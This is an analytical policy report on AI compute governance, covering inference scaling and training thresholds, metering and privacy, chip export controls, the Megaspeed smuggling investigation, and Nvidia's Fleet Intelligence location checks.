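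Extra computation does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly found that, within computer security, larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but did not meaningfully improve how well models investigated attacks. The best model at investigating attacks used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones.

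Even on Cybench, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one unnamed model gained almost nothing from a much larger token budget. The model may have been unable to use the extra tokens well. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the test setup can also produce a flat result, because a model can't benefit from more computation if the rules stop it from retrying or checking its work.

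Two papers from late summer 2026 suggest when the gains from extra tokens shrink. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents assigned to train other models. On school mathematics, an agent made about 90% of its progress in the first half of its token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. When a task needed a strategy that the agent hadn't started with, it used more tokens to refine its existing plan. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They kept improving across that range, but eventually each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before. Once the gains from a long attempt shrink enough, it is better to use the same tokens on several separate attempts.

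Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending on inference may be rising partly because people are giving models larger tasks, and not only because models are using more computation on the same task. Larger tasks would have cost more to give to a person too. AISI's results fit this explanation fairly well. In hacking and software, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Each of AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost less than $60, which would buy only an hour or two of a skilled person's time.

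### Four quantities

"Inference compute" can mean at least four things, so a rule has to specify which one it limits. The figures in the table are for a model with 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters and exclude the extra computation that very long texts require.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | For this model |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 2 × active parameters | 2 × 10^11 FLOP |
| FLOP per answer | FLOP per token × tokens processed | 2 × 10^14 FLOP for 1,000 tokens |
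| FLOP/s of a deployment | FLOP per token × tokens processed per second | 10^18 FLOP/s at 5 million tokens a second |
| Lifetime total | Training compute + all inference so far | Grows for as long as anyone uses the model |

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes a third as much computation per token as training.

Suppose a company runs this model on enough chips to get 10^18 useful operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that takes 2,500 H100s. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, the chips can process 5 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the company can run 100,000 copies at once. After 116 days, or about 10^7 seconds, the copies will have performed 10^25 operations and processed 50 trillion tokens.

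Training the model on about 17 trillion tokens would also have taken 10^25 FLOP, so those 116 days double its lifetime total. Ord says that inference usually exceeds training over the life of a leading commercial model. His rough formula omits the factors of 6 for training and 2 for inference, so it implies that inference computation matches training computation once the model has generated as many tokens as it was trained on. With those factors included, the model must generate three times as many tokens.

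Adding inference to a training threshold is a poor fix, because a lifetime total mostly measures how popular a model is. The 50 trillion tokens in the example could be 50 billion short replies or a million jobs of 50 million tokens each. The total would be 10^25 FLOP either way, but the long jobs would reveal far more of what the model can do.

A single long job, however, adds little to the total. If the model processes 50 million tokens from scratch, it uses 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. AISI found large gains in ability at budgets of that size. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do therefore needs to consider the computation used per answer and test the model with a generous amount.

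### What this does to training thresholds

Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has become somewhat less pessimistic about thresholds. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he saw the growth of inference as a threat to them, but by October 2025 he was arguing that it complicates thresholds but does not make them useless.

Ord's argument relies on an Epoch AI estimate that multiplying inference by 10 can improve results as much as multiplying pre-training by 3 to 10. He imagines a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. With 10,000 times more inference per task, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. This is possible but far from certain, because Epoch AI's range makes four tenfold increases in inference equivalent to 81 to 10,000 times as much pre-training. The model might therefore match one trained with anything from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28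 FLOP. Ord adds that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a factor of roughly a hundred or a thousand.

Cost limits this too. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the computation costs $100. A company couldn't offer that for every question, but someone with a few very valuable or dangerous questions could afford it. Ord therefore thinks that heavy reliance on inference would make stolen models less useful to thieves who want to run them at scale. It could also let more models help someone who needs only a few good answers, for example about making a weapon.

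Using more computation per answer also reduces the number of copies of a model that a developer can run. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated that they could run millions of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A new model would then affect the world more slowly, and Ord thinks the first human-level systems might even cost more than human workers. AISI's $60 ceiling suggests that costs haven't risen that far, at least for hacking tasks.

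Ord would keep training thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute, and they also benefit from extra inference. But he wants regulators to consider how a model performs with a large inference budget. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models already tells developers to take inference into account. Ord also considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained specifically to use a lot of inference, although he concedes that this would complicate the rules. Regulators could instead rely more on tests of ability. The European Commission can do this under its power to designate models, but California's SB 53 doesn't allow it.

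Pistillo and Villalobos address the same problem in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), though not in direct reply to Ord. They propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding that to the total. But the conversion rate varies widely between tasks, and would be high for hacking and close to zero for HealthBench. A customer could also change the amount of inference after the developer had reported its figure.

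In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that training compute does not determine the capability of the leading models, and he accepts thresholds only as a first filter. He is right about what training totals miss. But Heim and Koessler also want thresholds only as a first filter, and the evidence on inference is a reason for regulators to examine some models below the threshold, not to ignore those above it.

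### One conversation or a whole fleet?

Aguirre's speed limits, 10^18 FLOP/s for reporting and 10^20 FLOP/s as a cap, raise a similar question about what to measure. He defines a system's rate by the computation behind its next output, but for a model that runs steadily, he equates that rate with the speed of the whole cluster.

These descriptions agree if a cluster is producing one output at a time. But a commercial service handles thousands of unrelated conversations on the same chips. The table shows how much the figures depend on what counts as the "system". It assumes the example model, 50 tokens a second per copy and 40% utilisation on H100s.

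| What counts as one system | Useful speed in FLOP/s | Must report? | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 10^13 | No | No |
| 1,000 agents working together | 10^16 | No | No |
| A service on 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 | 6.6 × 10^18 | Yes | No |
| A service on 100,000 H100s, the size of xAI's Memphis site in July 2024 | 4 × 10^19 | Yes | No |
| A service on 300,000 H100s across several sites | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes |

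If the limit applies to one conversation, it covers practically nobody. Even a user who has 1,000 copies of a model attempt the same problem reaches only a hundredth of the reporting threshold.

If it applies to the whole fleet, any company with more than 2,500 busy H100s has to report, and a popular chatbot could become illegal just by gaining users. The company could avoid the cap by dividing the service between two models, without changing what either could do. The result also depends on whether useful speed or top speed is counted. The service on 100,000 H100s is well under the cap by useful speed, but the chips' combined top speed is about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the cap.

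The most sensible reading is probably the one in between. Under Aguirre's causal graph, an agent's computation counts towards another agent's output if the second agent reads what the first one wrote. Agents that exchange messages would therefore form one system, while two strangers using the same chatbot would not. 100,000 copies of the example model would have to work together to reach the reporting threshold, and 10 million to reach the cap. This reading fits Aguirre's aim of preventing superintelligence better than a limit on the number of customers does.

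But this reading is also the hardest to enforce. An inspector can estimate a fleet's speed from the number of chips, but finding out which copies are working together requires knowing what each copy sends and to which others.

### What providers can measure now

Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. He based the ratings on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service, mostly as it stood in May 2026. A colleague independently rated seven of them, agreeing with him on five and differing by one step on the other two.

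The table gives the ratings most relevant to measuring computation. "Now" means that at least one major provider already uses the basic technology, not that a regulator could trust the result.

| Measurement | When | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each request | Now | All four providers record them for billing |
| Reasoning tokens and reused text | Now | All four count them separately |
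| Customer's identity and request history | Now | All four keep accounts and logs |
| Which experts handled a request, in mixture-of-experts models | 2–3 years | The system generates the data, but no provider shares it |
| Attestation that a particular model ran on protected hardware | 2–3 years | Cloud companies offer the hardware, but not as part of their main model services |
| A signed certificate for every output | 5–10 years | Research designs |
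| A mathematical proof of the whole computation | 5–10 years | Demonstrations on small models |
| Energy used by each request | Speculative | Data centres have power meters, but no provider reports energy by request |

The energy rating seems too pessimistic. Ansari says that the power meters exist and that providers have chosen not to share the readings, which is close to how he describes the expert data. Dividing a chip's power among the requests it handles at once would take some work, but that looks more like an engineering problem than a gap in scientific knowledge.

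The token counts are the most useful measurement available now, but to convert them to operations, a regulator would have to multiply them by twice the number of active parameters, which many developers keep secret. The regulator would also have to treat reused text separately, because when a user sends a long document again, the provider can often retrieve its earlier calculations instead of repeating them. Counting every token at the full rate would overstate the computation, perhaps by a lot for agents that reread their own notes hundreds of times.

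All of these figures come from the provider. Ansari finds that the tools work reasonably well with a cooperative provider and ordinary users, but none is adequate against a state running models on its own hardware. They also don't cover a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. A law based on token records would therefore apply mainly to companies that already keep them.

### The privacy cost of metering

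A developer trains a model once, but users may send it millions of requests a day, some about their health, their legal troubles or their employer's plans. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting. He says it is unsettled whether privacy laws, including the European Union's GDPR, would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. One request may also involve a user, a provider and a data centre in three different countries.

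Providers already keep some of this information. OpenAI normally stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Giving a regulator access would go a step further. Even token counts without any text can reveal a lot once they are linked to a name. For example, an observer could infer from a sudden jump in a company's usage that it had started a large project.

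How much a regulator needs to see depends on what it wants to limit. For limits on a fleet's speed or a model's lifetime total, a provider could add up the tokens for each model and report one number a month, without naming customers. To enforce a limit on computation per answer, the provider would have to check every job but could report only the few unusually large ones. A limit on groups of cooperating agents requires the most intrusive records, because someone has to trace messages between accounts to tell a thousand agents on one project from a thousand separate customers. Protected hardware could in principle do some of this checking without revealing the messages to anyone, but Ansari notes that no legal framework yet exists for requiring it while protecting privacy.

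## The AI chip supply chain and the Megaspeed case

A regulator can check a developer's reported total against its hardware only if someone other than the developer knows what hardware it has. This is easiest to learn before the chips reach a data centre, because very few companies can make them. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China, and its experience shows how hard it is to track chips after they are sold.

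### One chip's route to a data centre

Nvidia designs chips but doesn't make them. It sends each design to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds up the circuits in layers on discs of silicon. For the finest layers, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern onto the silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it. Without this memory, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. TSMC or a subcontractor joins the processor and memory in a step called packaging. A server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Gigabyte then mounts eight packaged chips in a server, or 72 in a rack, and sells the system to a cloud company, often through distributors. AMD and Google also design AI chips and depend on mostly the same suppliers.

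The shares in the table are rounded industry estimates, mostly for 2025.

| Step | Largest companies | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, over 80% of AI chips sold to other companies | Orders and buyers |
| Lithography | ASML, all extreme-ultraviolet machines | Who owns each machine |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced processors | Serial number or secret key in the silicon |
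| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, over half; Samsung and Micron, nearly all the rest | Stacks shipped to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC, most AI chips | Serial number of the finished chip |
| Servers | Foxconn, about 40% by its own account | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about 60% of all cloud spending | Location, customer and hours of use |

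Records from the lithography and memory steps can only put an upper limit on the number of chips made. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 needs eight stacks of memory, so a company that received 800,000 stacks can't have made more than 100,000 B200s. Packaging is the natural place to register a serial number, since that is where the finished chip first exists. A secret key also has to be installed before the chip leaves the factory. But every later seller has to keep the sales record up to date.

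The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, already requires some paperwork from chip manufacturers. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a manufacturer must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips. BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome this presumption, which depend on the government approving the designer or packager, or on the designer meeting set criteria. The presumption makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips from TSMC by passing them off as something else.

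### The case for controlling chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, bases its case for regulating computation on four properties. Computation is detectable, since a large AI project needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since chips are physical objects that a government can keep from someone. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies. The paper's suggested measures include an international registry of AI chips.

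They also predicted that companies would get around controls "via chip smuggling, using non-controlled chips, or accessing cloud compute" (quoted in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). All three have happened. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits.

### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its best guess was 140,000. If those were all H100s working together at 40% utilisation, they would pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

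Evidence from journalists suggests a similar scale. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* describes an investigation based on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. According to the investigation, at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. The B200 was the most widely available, and was sold in units for about $489,000 each. If each unit held the usual eight chips, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year at that pace.

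Criminal cases give a firmer minimum, although prosecutors still have to prove many of the allegations. In 2025 the Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Gomes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that prosecutors later accused people associated with Supermicro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found much less in trade records, with only $13.4 million worth of restricted chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025.

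The controls had some effect, since Chinese buyers paid about 50% more than Americans for the smuggled servers. But that premium won't stop a well-funded company, and one seller compared choosing a vendor to shopping at a seafood market.

The government can also undo its own controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than six times the best guess for the number smuggled in a year. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

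### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In 2023 it grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state-backed investors. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and had allegedly either let Chinese companies use them or sent them on to China (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*). Many companies believed it was legal to rent chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, but sending the same chips to China required a licence.

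The public evidence that chips went missing is mostly a mismatch between the number Megaspeed imported and the number its data centres appear to hold. According to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a secondhand account of customs records, Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, yet Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. American officials also noticed that the imports didn't match the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

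At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 136,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts. In April 2026, a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract, freeing 68.4 megawatts for another company. The gap between these figures doesn't prove that chips were missing, since Megaspeed had other sites and some of the chips may have been in storage. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says that his company studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one".

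The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes what followed, based on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, although prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other smuggling cases.

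If the customs records are right, more Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed that autumn, months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. They may have come from earlier orders or through server makers and distributors. Even when a chipmaker stops selling to a company, it may not be able to keep its chips from ending up there.

Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. A year later, police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of false declarations by Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed director, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). They are still investigating the company and six other people. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had travelled further. In an earlier server case, Singapore's home affairs minister said the country had "no visibility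 beyond our borders" (CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*).

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them goods covered by American export controls, which the department will normally refuse, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba called that listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed had said a week earlier that it complied with the export controls.

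Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubts that the listing will do much. The department left out the Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended the listing to more goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the chips at issue here, so the likely gap is less powerful chips made abroad.

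### A serial number in Shanghai

Later that month, Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. Its reporters had read Chinese filings that gave the serial number of the rack, which a company had offered as security for a loan. They looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. It later matched the number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 but couldn't explain how the rack had reached China, according to *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia* on the Russian site Astera. Nothing published so far shows that Megaspeed supplied the rack.

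The serial number identified the maker and the first buyer, but nobody had to record what happened afterwards. With a registry of resales, an inspector could have gone to the last registered owner and asked to see the rack. The inspector would also have had to check that it was the right rack. In the Supermicro case, the accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and shipped the real ones onward. Checks that a chip can perform on itself would help, and Nvidia now plans to require many foreign cloud customers to run software that can report where their chips are.

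### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. An American rule from 2023 barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, wherever the chips were going, but didn't expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

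A new BIS rule to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers companies based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts renting them to such a company above the limit. Operators already doing so have 90 days to get one.

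Total processing performance is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits used for each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its total processing performance is roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the result is the same. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, which is the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of about 330 chips because it counts a newer, faster chip.

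WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. It is low for a cloud company, but the rule limits speed and not total computation, so a developer with enough time could still do a large amount of computation below it. On 750 H100s, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about five months, and reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take a little over a year at 40% utilisation.

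Spreading the work over several sites doesn't legally avoid the limit, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that work as a single pooled resource (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). But suppose a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated companies and coordinated them with its own software. Each company would see a customer below the limit, and only someone with all 20 customer lists could find all 14,000 chips. The developer could also hire a company from another country to train the model, but the rule covers that arrangement if the supplier has reason to know about it.

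The rule therefore depends heavily on what data centres know about their customers. Suppliers have to ask data centres whether Chinese owners control any of those customers, and if a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient is an American company. They must report these exempt sales to BIS every month, listing the buyer, destination, product and quantity. Serial numbers apparently aren't required, so the reports wouldn't identify a particular chip that later turned up in Shanghai.

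It isn't clear that BIS has the power to do all of this. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill to extend its authority, but the bill has not become law. BIS now says that some rentals were already illegal under the 2023 rule. Congress may settle part of the question. Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders agreed in early December to use the annual defence bill to restrict remote access, limit chipmaking tools and require exported chips to be tracked.

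### Limits of the control point

China also makes its own AI chips. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 that year. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a top speed of about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly 80% of an H100's. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 of them would perform 10^26 operations in 18 days. American controls therefore can't prevent China from training models above either legal threshold, but they can limit how many it trains and how widely it can run them. Gomes, citing Epoch AI, reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Chinese manufacturers lack extreme-ultraviolet machines and have struggled to get enough high-bandwidth memory.

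Chinese production is a bigger problem for a worldwide count of computation. A registry kept by Nvidia and TSMC would omit every chip that Huawei makes in China, and a foreign government can't force a Chinese factory to report its chips' serial numbers. An agreement to limit computation would require China to open its supply chain to inspection, which it has little reason to do while other countries use theirs against it.

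A registry that started today would miss many of the chips already in use. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had sold about 4 million chips of the H100's generation. One percent of them, 40,000 chips, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days at 40% utilisation. But today's chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing capacity, falling to an eighth in three years if capacity doubles every year. Older chips also break down, and Nvidia could ask for a serial number and location before replacing one.

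Developers can make large projects harder to see by spreading them over many sites. Chips normally exchange results after every training step, which is impractical over slow connections. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes and would take about 27 minutes on a one-gigabit line. A method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo lets each site train on its own for hundreds of steps between exchanges. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on three continents. Training on a trillion tokens took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the European threshold.

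Larger runs of this kind would be hard to spot from their power use. If a developer divided 10,000 H100s among 20 sites, each site would draw only about 0.75 megawatts. But the developer would still have to acquire all 10,000 chips, so good sales records could reveal a project that satellite images and power data did not.

More efficient algorithms are harder for export controls to address, because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, then by December 2026 a hundred H100s could train a model in three and a half months that matches a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023. If it improves 6-fold a year, the training would take two weeks. Export controls that have let tens of thousands of chips through will not stop someone from getting a hundred.

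Keeping chips from a rival still preserves a lead at the frontier, as defenders of the controls can fairly argue, even if the rival soon matches last year's models. But enforcement may take longer than that lead lasts. Epoch AI estimates that open models catch up within about a year, while the Commerce Department took about two years, possibly longer, to list Megaspeed after it began investigating the company.

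## Nvidia's location checks and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia now has software called Fleet Intelligence that is supposed to report where its chips are. With such reports, nobody would have needed a warranty database to trace the rack in Shanghai. Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check that exported AI chips haven't been diverted to countries such as China. Both are aimed at smuggling, but a regulator who wants to count computation also needs to know which chips exist and where they are.

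### What the customer installs

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance tool for data centres. The customer installs a small program on each server that holds AI chips. The program collects readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them. When the tool became generally available in May 2026, Nvidia said the program could read data but not change anything on the server. The tool is free, and Nvidia has published the program's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

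The agent's readings for each chip include power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and error codes, according to the code's documentation (Nvidia, 2026). The agent also records the server's network and disk activity and software versions. The service keeps this data for a year by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. The customer supplies these zones, so they don't verify where a server is. Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of the user documentation, explains that the agent passes the zone's name to the service, and that a server without one appears as "Unassigned". An operator with a server in Shanghai could enter "Malaysia", and the dashboard would show Malaysia.

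Customers can also stop reporting. Nvidia's *Usage* gives a one-line command that deletes the agent's credentials, after which the agent sends nothing until someone enrols it again. This is useful when a company retires old machines, but a smuggler could use the same command before shipping a server to China. An inspector would therefore have to treat missing reports as a warning sign, which requires a list of the chips that should be reporting.

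### How a chip proves its identity

Nvidia also uses remote attestation on its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent collects signed measurements of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and settings and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail.

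Passing the check is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware took part in it, and this is much harder to fake than a serial number on a label. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case, for example, would have failed unless they contained genuine chips.

The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can run the agent but not the identity check, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. For these chips, the service must rely on what the customer's server software reports. An operator who altered that software could report chips that weren't there. The gap is large because Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper chips by October 2025.

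A regulator who accepts a passing result has to trust Nvidia, which makes the chip, sets the reference values, decides whether the check is passed and earns money from the data centre's orders.

### Working out distance from delay

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's software would estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers (republished in Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*). The method works because no signal can travel faster than light, about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum.

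Suppose a server whose position is known sends a random number to a chip, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signal has covered the distance between them twice, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. If the signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip is therefore at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so the limit is 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. A cautious verifier would use 1,500 km, because an owner could send the signal part of the way by radio, which is faster.

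The real distance is usually well below the limit because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, only 6 would be left for travel, and the limit would fall to 900 km. But the verifier can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it is sure that the chip can't sign faster. If signing took 100 milliseconds and the verifier subtracted nothing, the limit would be at least 15,000 km, which covers most of the world. A useful check therefore needs either a fast signature or a reliable figure for the signing time.

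An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. A relay computer next to Nvidia's server wouldn't help, because the random number would still have to travel to the chip and back. The owner also couldn't prepare the answer in advance without knowing the number. But the owner could beat the check by extracting the chip's private key and putting it in a computer near the server.

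The table shows the shortest possible delays for a server in Singapore. The distances are approximate, and the fibre figures assume a perfectly straight cable.

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Shortest delay at light speed in vacuum | Shortest delay through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Southern tip of Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
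| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 25 ms | 38 ms |

A signed reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore show that a chip was not in Shanghai, or even on Hainan. Malaysia is a fairly easy case because it is far from China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a server there would have to receive the reply within little more than a millisecond to rule out mainland China.

A slow reply doesn't establish where a chip is, because a busy network can delay a message from a chip that is where it should be. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to pass. Some chips in the right place would still fail because of faults or poor connections. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed this way on a given day, someone would have to follow up on 1,000 of them.

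It isn't clear how much of this Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does. A company official told Reuters that its accuracy would be comparable to that of other internet services. The company's May 2026 announcement describes the identity check in some detail but doesn't mention measuring delay. When Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers that November, it still didn't explain how audits would verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

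The missing detail matters because a timed reply can locate a chip only if it comes from the chip itself. If Nvidia only timed its messages to the agent, an operator could run the agent on an ordinary computer in Malaysia and feed it readings from chips in China. The delay would then indicate the location of the computer rather than the chips.

### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia described the planned software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs pointed out that operators can decline to use an optional tool, which limits its usefulness against smuggling.

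Nvidia began pressing some customers to enrol in Fleet Intelligence in November 2026. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by Tom's Hardware, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool would let them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" (quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from Congress the next day about whether restricted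 chips had reached China.

Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of those in use. It equals 2.5% of the Hopper chips sold by October 2025 and is fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The new requirement will raise the number, but it doesn't appear to cover American cloud companies or businesses that buy chips for their own use.

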